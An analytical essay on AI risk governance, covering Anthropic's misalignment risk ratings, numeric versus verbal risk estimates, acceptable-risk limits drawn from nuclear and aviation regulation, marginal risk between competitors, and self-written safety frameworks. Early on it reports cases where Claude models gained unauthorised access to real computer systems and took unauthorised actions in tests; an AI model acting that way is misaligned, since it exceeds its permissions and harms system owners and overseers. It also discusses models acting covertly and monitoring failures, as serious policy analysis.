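Anthropic set up a calculation of this kind in its August 2026 risk report but gave the values in words instead of numbers. It defined the risk from misalignment as the total catastrophic harm expected from misalignment after safeguards, and split that harm by the kind of misalignment that would cause it. Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would show up across a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions so narrow that testing could plausibly miss them.

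For each kind of misalignment, the risk is the product of three factors: the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic rates these factors as follows, sometimes combining the first two.

| Kind of misalignment | Occurrence and harm | Will safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
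| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Two further claims cover what the table leaves out. One is that Anthropic has thought of enough threats, and the other is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The claim that models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly supports many of the ratings, though it is not a factor in the multiplication. If models could hide what they were doing, Anthropic could learn little from the absence of bad behaviour in its tests.

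In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview put the overall risk at "very low", though higher than before. In August, the company raised it to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these incidents. In three cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In all of these tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

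Anthropic reached the new rating without revising the factors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes the company as writing that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Raising a rating for this reason is sound when the estimate is close to zero. In an invented example, an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 10%. The overall chance is then about 0.6%, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

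Mowshowitz agrees that the uncertainty alone justifies "low", and leans towards "medium" himself. He also noticed that the total risk could not be "very low", because Anthropic rates one part of it, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as low, and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic would probably have caught this if it had used numbers instead of words.

### Whether words avoid the problem

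Critics of risk modelling complain of false precision. A figure of $90 million looks like a measurement, and people tend to repeat it without the range. That is a good reason to publish the range first, but not to replace numbers with words, which are also imprecise and don't show by how much. Suppose a report calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm from it. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 70%, and another 5% and 50%. The first would then put the risk of harm at 0.3% (1% × 30%) and the second at 2.5% (5% × 50%), about eight times as high, without either knowing that they disagreed.

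Missing scenarios are a more serious problem. A total includes only the harms that somebody thought of, so any omission makes it too low, and no simulation can correct for this. Mowshowitz argues, in objecting to Anthropic's list of threats, that ruling out the dangers a company has planned for gives little assurance about the ones it hasn't. He also points out that the list concerns intentional harm, while much of the harm in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental. The verbal rating has the same gap, but a number may do more damage if readers treat it as the whole risk.

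Multiplication also goes wrong when the steps depend on each other. The simulation for the hospital example treated the inputs as unrelated. But a model that is better at hacking than expected could attract more attackers, help more of them succeed and increase the damage each one does. If the three inputs always rise and fall together, the chance that expected damage exceeds $500 million a year goes from about 4% to about 15%, although the central estimate remains $90 million. Murray and colleagues recognise that simple ways of combining claims often assume independence, but they rely on ranges and simulation to reach confident conclusions anyway. Simulation helps only if the modellers build the dependence into it. Wisakanto and colleagues' formula allows for dependence because each probability takes the previous step as given, but experts still have to estimate those probabilities.

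Anthropic's argument has this weakness too. Mowshowitz disputes the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If Anthropic had missed such misalignment, its monitoring would already have failed, and the company could hardly rely on it to limit the harm. The cybersecurity incidents make this worry more concrete. By his account, Anthropic ran tests with unintended internet access 141,006 times and discovered the three break-ins only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

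Experts' estimates may also stay too close to the first number they see, which is called anchoring. In Murray and colleagues' procedure, the baseline comes before the estimate with AI, and in a Delphi study the experts see each other's answers. Agreement after three rounds may therefore reflect shared information or a shared starting point. Researchers could find out which by randomly splitting a panel in half and giving each half a different starting figure. Anchoring also affects verbal ratings, such as when a company starts from the "very low" rating it gave last time, and it is harder to detect there.

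On balance, the reply that words hide the same guesses is right, but it supports some uses of numbers more than others. For cybercrime, where attacks are frequent and the losses can be measured in money, companies could publish estimates with ranges now and correct them as losses occur. For misalignment, there are no past catastrophes to count, so a figure would mostly reflect the company's opinion. Anthropic could still publish the range of probability and harm that it means by "low". This would require no more precision than Wisakanto and colleagues' bands. Readers could then tell whether the move from "very low" meant that the risk had doubled or had grown a hundredfold, and could compare the risk with the level they consider acceptable.

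## How much risk is acceptable, and who bears it?

When a company rates its risk as "low", readers still need to know whether that is low enough. Nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries have long used numbers to define acceptable risk, basing them on accident records, public inquiries and a fair amount of judgement.

### Where the older limits came from

Britain's limits grew out of a dispute over the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE issued a first version for public comment in 1988 and a revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, in 1992. It calls a risk tolerable if people are willing to live with it for a benefit, provided that somebody controls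 it and keeps trying to reduce it.

HSE based its figures on risks that people already ran. Apart from fishermen and small groups such as divers, no British workers ordinarily accepted a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000, so HSE made that the limit for workers. It set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Below 1 in a million, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, it saw no reason to demand further spending on safety. Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept its general limit but adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could achieve it.

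Between the upper limit and 1 in a million, companies must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In its guidance for inspectors, HSE adds that a company cannot use a shortage of money as an excuse, and that a practice may be inadequate even if the whole industry follows it. HSE (2025) is reviewing that guidance but does not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework.

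This rule matters more in practice than the upper limits. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work in 1999/2000, roughly a twentieth of the rate the limit allows.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals for reactors relative to the other risks people face. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) traces the goals to recommendations by the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC approved them in 1986, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that they aimed for people near a plant to "bear no significant additional risk to life and health". The NRC took this to mean that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of prompt death from all other accidents. If other accidents killed 1 person in 2,000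 each year, reactor accidents could add 1 in 2 million. The NRC applied the same percentage to cancer deaths from running the plant. Many people in the industry had argued for 1%. The goals were not a regulation, but the NRC used them to judge whether existing plants needed new safety measures.

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit is usually derived from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Engineers assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

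Limits on acceptable risk differ widely between industries and countries. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. They found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. So AI companies can learn from older industries how to set a limit, but they won't find a figure there that everyone accepts.

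### What AI lacks

Regulators could use these limits because they had data on failures. HSE could count deaths on building sites. Major nuclear accidents were too rare to count, so engineers combined the failure rates of a plant's components and then allowed for human error. HSE judged that such hard-to-predict factors would raise the likelihood of a large release of radioactivity by less than a factor of ten. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of an AI model, and researchers have a poor understanding of why models fail.

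The harms from a nuclear plant were also limited in extent. Koessler and colleagues note that the NRC's goal for individuals covers people within one mile of a plant, and its goal for the wider population those within 50 miles. An AI model could contribute to a cyberattack or a pandemic anywhere, and the worst outcomes companies consider have no obvious upper limit.

Finally, a regulator could enforce the limits. A British company could not run a reactor without a licence from HSE's inspectors, who could check the company's calculations themselves. AI companies mostly choose their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

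A company needs good risk estimates to show that it meets a limit, but it can say how much risk it would accept without them. The missing data are therefore a weaker excuse for having no limit than they first appear. HSE and the NRC both published figures while stressing how uncertain their estimates were.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company or regulator would first set a risk threshold. It would then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, at what level of ability the risk would exceed the threshold, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. That level of ability would become the capability threshold. The company would rely mainly on capability thresholds in everyday decisions because it can test abilities more reliably than it can estimate risk.

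In a hypothetical example, a company accepts at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that its model enables a deadly biological attack. Ten people a year try to use the model for such an attack, and safeguards stop nine of them. The one who gets through can have at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, so the company should set its capability threshold at the test result that corresponds to that chance. If safeguards stopped 99% of attempts, the company could release a model that gave an attacker who got past them a 1-in-100 chance of success.

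A common measure of risk would allow comparisons between dangers. Without one, a company's thresholds for hacking and biological threats may permit very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. A limit set in advance is also harder to adjust to suit the results.

A company that knows the risk threshold has a reason to produce an estimate just below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several assessors. For example, one would judge how likely an attacker is to acquire a pathogen, and another how likely the attacker is to release it. They also think risk estimates are too unreliable for a threshold to determine decisions alone, so they recommend that thresholds only inform decisions for now.

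That is sensible, but a limit that a company can override doesn't constrain it much. It would help if, as they suggest, exceeding the limit triggered a notice to the board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the decision.

Later work suggests that companies have barely started to define how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because the framework promised "acceptable" risk without defining the word. The evaluators point out that the company must already be operating with some tolerance, so it could state it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes companies' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

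The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) separates the point at which an ability could enable extreme harm from the point at which a model is safe enough to deploy with its safeguards. A risk threshold would be most useful for deciding when a model is safe enough to deploy. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget", which limits how much each component of an AI system may add to the total risk. It updates its risk estimates while people use the system, since new data or a new setting can change the risk of the same model.

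### Added risk depends on the starting point

Anyone setting one of these limits has to decide whether it applies to absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total, and marginal risk is the difference from a chosen baseline. In the earlier example of attacks on hospitals, the absolute risk with AI was $90 million a year and the marginal risk was $50 million.

Marginal risk is often the right thing to measure because it shows how much a decision changes the risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies it to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If such a model can do only what cheap tools already do, releasing it adds little risk. The framework also warns that a comparison on release day is not enough, since users may later retrain the model in ways that weaken its protections.

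The increase in risk should be measured in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For some dangers, the increase is the whole risk. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control over AI has no baseline in the usual sense, because the risk would not exist without AI.

A model can pass or fail a risk limit depending on the baseline used. In an invented example, the yearly chance of a terrible attack is 1% without AI, each new model raises it by 0.1 percentage points, and a company is allowed to add at most 0.5 points.

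| Release | Yearly chance of an attack | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 5th | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 6th | 1.6% | 0.1 points | 0.6 points, over the limit |
| 20th | 3.0% | 0.1 points | 2.0 points, over the limit |

If the company compares each model with the one before, all twenty pass and the risk triples, whereas using the world before AI as the baseline would force it to stop at the sixth. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially. For example, if each release were allowed to raise the total risk by a tenth, twenty releases could multiply it by almost seven.

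*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline, and a fixed baseline like this should prevent drift. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors. A company could use such a clause to weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards.

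### Anthropic's rule for marginal risk

Anthropic's May 2025 framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The framework in force since July 2026 handles this situation mainly by requiring disclosure and approval. These requirements apply when Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is relatively low.

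In that case, Anthropic must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in its risk report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Normally, approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

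Anthropic argues that no developer controls the total risk alone, and that if it paused, careless rivals would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Some of the promises in its framework therefore depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that passes its threshold for automated research, and clear evidence shows that no rival is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their overall standard or delay until it can. It admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

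The argument is strongest if a pause would send customers and researchers to a more dangerous company. But it depends on a prediction about rivals, made by a company that would lose money if it paused. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Each rival could describe Anthropic's models in the same way, and then every company would blame the others for the total risk. The rule also sets no level of total risk at which Anthropic would have to stop regardless of what its competitors did.

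Williams and colleagues warn that a company comparing itself with a competitor may overestimate the rival's model or fail to see its safeguards. Even an accurate comparison would not show that weaker safeguards are harmless. A criminal might not know about the more dangerous model, might find it hard to switch, or might do more damage by combining two models. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, also increase with the number of people using poorly protected models.

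They compare the legal position to a case in which a worker breathes asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold all five liable. I find this their most persuasive objection because it applies even when every company calculates its marginal risk correctly.

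### Ten companies at 1% each

Suppose ten companies each accept a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten avoid one in a given year is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6% a year. If nothing changed for a decade, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 63%.

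If ten companies each have a 1% chance of causing disaster in a year, the tenth raises the total from about 8.6% to 9.6%. Each of the ten can therefore truthfully say that it adds less than one percentage point. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter objected that if three developers were each 80% likely to cause disaster, the last would raise the total only from 96% to 99.2%. The objection is correct when the risks are so large that disaster is nearly certain anyway, but at 1% each the risks barely overlap and the post's estimate is about right.

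It is a strong assumption that the companies' risks are independent. If one shared flaw would make all ten companies fail in the same year, the chance of any catastrophe that year would be only 1%, but there would then be ten. The expected number of catastrophes is one every ten years in both cases. An accident at one company could also raise the risk at others, for example by leading them to rush.

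If a catastrophe killed one person in ten, a single company's 1% yearly chance of causing one would give everyone in the world a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of death. That is HSE's limit for workers and ten times its limit for the public. Ten such companies would impose a risk of nearly 1 in 100. To keep the total within the public limit of 1 in 10,000, each company could accept only about a 0.01% yearly chance of catastrophe. Even that may be too lenient, since HSE holds that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

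Nuclear regulators faced the same problem. In 1988, HSE suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. By 1992, HSE still thought there must be some maximum number of reactors, but found it difficult or impossible to specify, because competing utilities might propose stations one at a time and nobody knew how safe future designs would be. HSE decided to apply a limit to each plant while keeping the total in mind.

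US regulators of rocket launches had an easier task. They first limited each of three hazards to 30 in a million, then replaced those limits with a single combined limit of 1 in 10,000. Setting a combined limit for AI would require someone with authority over all the companies, because no company can set its own share without knowing how many others there are and how much risk they take.

### A limit, a balance or consent

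A fixed limit protects people no matter how much others stand to gain. One reason it suits AI is that most of the people who might die in a catastrophe would have had no say in the decision and may have received little of the benefit. It is also harder to argue away under commercial pressure. HSE acknowledges the main objection, that fixed limits can lead regulators to focus on unrealistic worst cases and impose costs out of proportion to the benefits. Another problem is that if estimates of catastrophic risk could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, a company cannot convincingly show that its risk is below 0.01%.

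Cost-benefit analysis includes the benefits that would be lost through caution. Electricity kills about one person in a million each year in Britain, but HSE points out that it saves many more lives through heating, lighting and medical equipment. AI that speeds up medical research could also save more lives than it takes, so a limit that blocked it might lead to more deaths.

This method sets no upper limit on risk. A 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so anyone who expects AI to save nine million lives could justify taking that risk. But AI's total benefits are usually the wrong thing to weigh against the risk. If a company could remove most of the risk by waiting six months, it should weigh that reduction against only the benefits lost to the delay. HSE's rule requires this narrower comparison for each safety measure.

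The benefits are also hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators estimated the benefit to society from company revenue, a method that would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions that involve high uncertainty and hard-to-quantify harms.

People accept a higher risk when they choose it, as rock climbers do, than when somebody else imposes it, so the risks people take in cars are a doubtful guide to what AI companies may impose on them. But requiring each person's consent would give everyone a veto, and no power station or AI model could go ahead. In 1992, HSE said society should settle questions of acceptable risk through public discussion, representative institutions and the law. It described final judgements about tolerable risk as "not matters for experts alone" and left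 the weighing of nuclear power's benefits to Parliament and the public.

The three approaches work best together, much as HSE uses them. A public body would set an upper limit on the total risk from all companies, and below that limit each company would have to take every safety measure whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Companies could still use marginal risk to choose between safeguards, but not to justify exceeding the limit. Until risk estimates improve, regulators would have to use judgement in applying the limit, and a company that could not say roughly how its risk compared with the limit would have a weak case for going ahead.

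National consent would still leave out most of the people at risk. HSE noted in 1992 that an accident at some French reactors could affect southern Britain, but it could not include those reactors in its calculations, and British voters had no say over them. Almost everyone is in the same position as those voters with AI, because a few companies in a few countries make the decisions and a catastrophe could reach people anywhere.

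## Should companies write their own safety standards?

The companies that build frontier models also write most of the rules for managing the models' risks. They decide which threats to cover, where to set thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one, and they can revise these rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what changed, but it doesn't need anyone else's approval.

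There are good reasons to let companies write their own safety standards. Their staff see a new model first and know it best, and companies can revise their standards quickly as models change. When Anthropic wrote its first framework in September 2023, language models did little more than chat. By early 2026, they could use computers and carry out long tasks alone. Anthropic has revised the framework eight times, including five times in 2026. HSE took six years to turn Sir Frank Layfield's recommendation into its 1992 limits for nuclear power stations, though reactors changed much less in that time.

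One company's standard can also spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's, and lawmakers later borrowed the idea. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. That is plausible, though it probably works best for practices that are easy to copy.

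The main objection is that companies have a conflict of interest. A company earns money by releasing a model and pays for the safeguards, while most of the people at risk are outside the company. It therefore has reasons to write vague rules, and to rewrite clear ones when they become expensive to follow. Anthropic's framework is the best one to check for this problem, because it is the oldest and the company publishes its revisions.

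### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first framework consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes this passage from an online argument in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, cited the passage in reply and said the critic obviously hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic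 employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was a commitment they could not back out of.

The policy changed how Anthropic acted. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed better classifiers to block dangerous requests about weapons and activated the full set of protections in May 2025.

Meanwhile, Anthropic kept revising its rules. In October 2024, after a year under the first version, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version extended the deadline to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter one had led to rushed work. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold.

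In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before it developed models at the current one. Hubinger had cited a similar promise as evidence that the policy could halt development. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

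Each of these changes had a sensible explanation, and each made the framework easier to comply with. Other revisions made it stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review. But most of the revisions could have come either from a company that was learning or from one that was relaxing its standards, and outsiders have little evidence to tell which.

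### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy removed the promise to pause and listed the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the industry. The two lists differ most on AI that can automate research. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that companies make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research and keep comprehensive records of its internal AI development, but it does not guarantee that the result will be safe enough.

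The rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress and can change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because the company cannot meet it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, has given the fullest defence of it. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that a public goal is useful when it is ambitious but achievable. Blocking jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) was one such goal. It required work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without the policy.

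People generally understood the higher safety levels to require protection against theft by governments, and the research institute RAND had written that the strongest security of this kind was "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to comply in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

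He also argues that the old policy distorted the company's judgement of risk. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would force a company to stop, its staff will look hard for reasons to say the model hasn't. He expects the new risk reports to be more honest because a bad finding carries no automatic penalty.

His last main argument is that a lone pause would achieve little. Some rivals would treat it as an opportunity, and Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist" to politicians who saw no emergency. Part of the problem was that it had turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic says its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available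 by the time they ended.

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the rewrite at first but later came to accept it. They had never expected Anthropic to pause. If it wasn't going to, Anthropic could either keep its promise to pause and use an escape clause when the time came, or openly drop the promise and offer something in return. They prefer the second option because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

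They still see a loss, because people notice when a company pauses, while a report that admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies the release will cause less alarm. They also fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in exchange. They think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level of ability.

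### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He credits it with announcing the change in advance, and notes that hardly any of its critics want it to pause merely because it once said it would. But he objects that people chose careers and decided whether to support the company partly based on the belief that the commitment was firm, and that Anthropic benefited from that belief. He sees a pattern because many of the same people had earlier understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and then it did.

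Karnofsky replies that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. He wishes the original policy had not given that impression so strongly.

Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. The policy's text allowed the company to revise it, but readers who were told publicly that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" had little reason to expect the company to remove them once they looked burdensome. Karnofsky still makes a fairly strong case for the rewrite, but his case also counts against self-written standards, because it implies that a company can hold itself only to what it can do without falling far behind. He agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

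The new version is also vaguer. In its industry list, Anthropic repeatedly asks developers for a "strong argument" that a catastrophe is unlikely. In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz asks who decides whether an argument is strong, and answers that Anthropic presumably judges its own. Readers who trust Anthropic to do this may not trust every rival. Mowshowitz admits that the obvious alternative, a government with a veto over releases, could abuse that power. Anthropic suggests in its framework that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

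The Roadmap has done better than its critics might have expected. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that at least matched everything outside participants found through Anthropic's reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get results. But Anthropic chose the goal, stated "moderate confidence" of reaching it, and wrote the assessment that it had been met.

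### The threshold that kept moving

A company that writes its own safety standards can change a lot by redefining a term, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research. Until February 2026, a model crossed the first of two thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. In February, Anthropic still said that it could rule out having crossed this threshold only with difficulty. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, published two weeks later, kept only the higher threshold, at which AI compresses two years of progress into one, and removed the requirement to make that case.

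In April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold referred to doubling the pace of progress in AI, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because the threshold is supposed to detect a runaway acceleration. That is a reasonable aim, but a company whose AI was doing most of its research could stay below the threshold for as long as other obstacles held the total pace down. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

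Then, in November, Anthropic decided it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the sequence through the company's investor filings. Anthropic first said in an amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it reported in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet it. The next day, it announced in a second amendment that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the system card concerned a single model and the threshold's definition covers expected as well as observed progress. A few days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had found it plausible that the company's mid-July models were already past its early-warning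 threshold, though it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low.

Under the current framework, this finding does not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. But on 30 November the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next system. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January.

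The pause is evidence for Karnofsky's side, since Anthropic chose caution without a binding rule. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Six weeks may not qualify, and the cost is unclear, because *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. The pause also came amid growing criticism from people who work on AI safety, so outside pressure may have partly served the purpose of the old commitment. However, nobody outside the company could have required the pause or can prevent Anthropic from ending it early.

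### What happens when a rival is careless

Companies' promises also depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic's original framework allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also allowed this if any rival reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

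Version 3.0 has no such clause because it hardly needs one. GovAI's reviewers point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if others did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more to adopt, though it might not delay a release to do so. Mowshowitz noticed that the commitments leave out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with worse safeguards, and he presumes that Anthropic would then go ahead.

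OpenAI's 2025 framework sets more conditions. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the recommended safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them, but it did not say how far it would depart from the recommendations.

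OpenAI's clause is the best of these because it limits how far standards can fall in one step. But it leaves every judgement to OpenAI, and several companies with such clauses could lower their standards in turn, each citing the company before it as justification.

### Outsiders' grades

In 2025, the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve of the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and handles risks, and who is responsible for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The frameworks were weakest at stating a numerical limit on risk, specifying the AI abilities that would make a company pause, and searching systematically for risks that nobody has thought of yet. A framework that combined the best practice from all twelve would have scored only about 50%.

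The low scores partly reflect SaferAI's demanding idea of a good framework. SaferAI builds numerical risk models, so it marks down companies that set thresholds only for abilities. Another evaluator could reasonably choose different weights. SaferAI also grades what companies write, not what they do. A company could gain marks by promising a pause that it would never carry out, and lose them by admitting this, as Anthropic did in 2026. The grades are most useful for finding what is missing from a framework.

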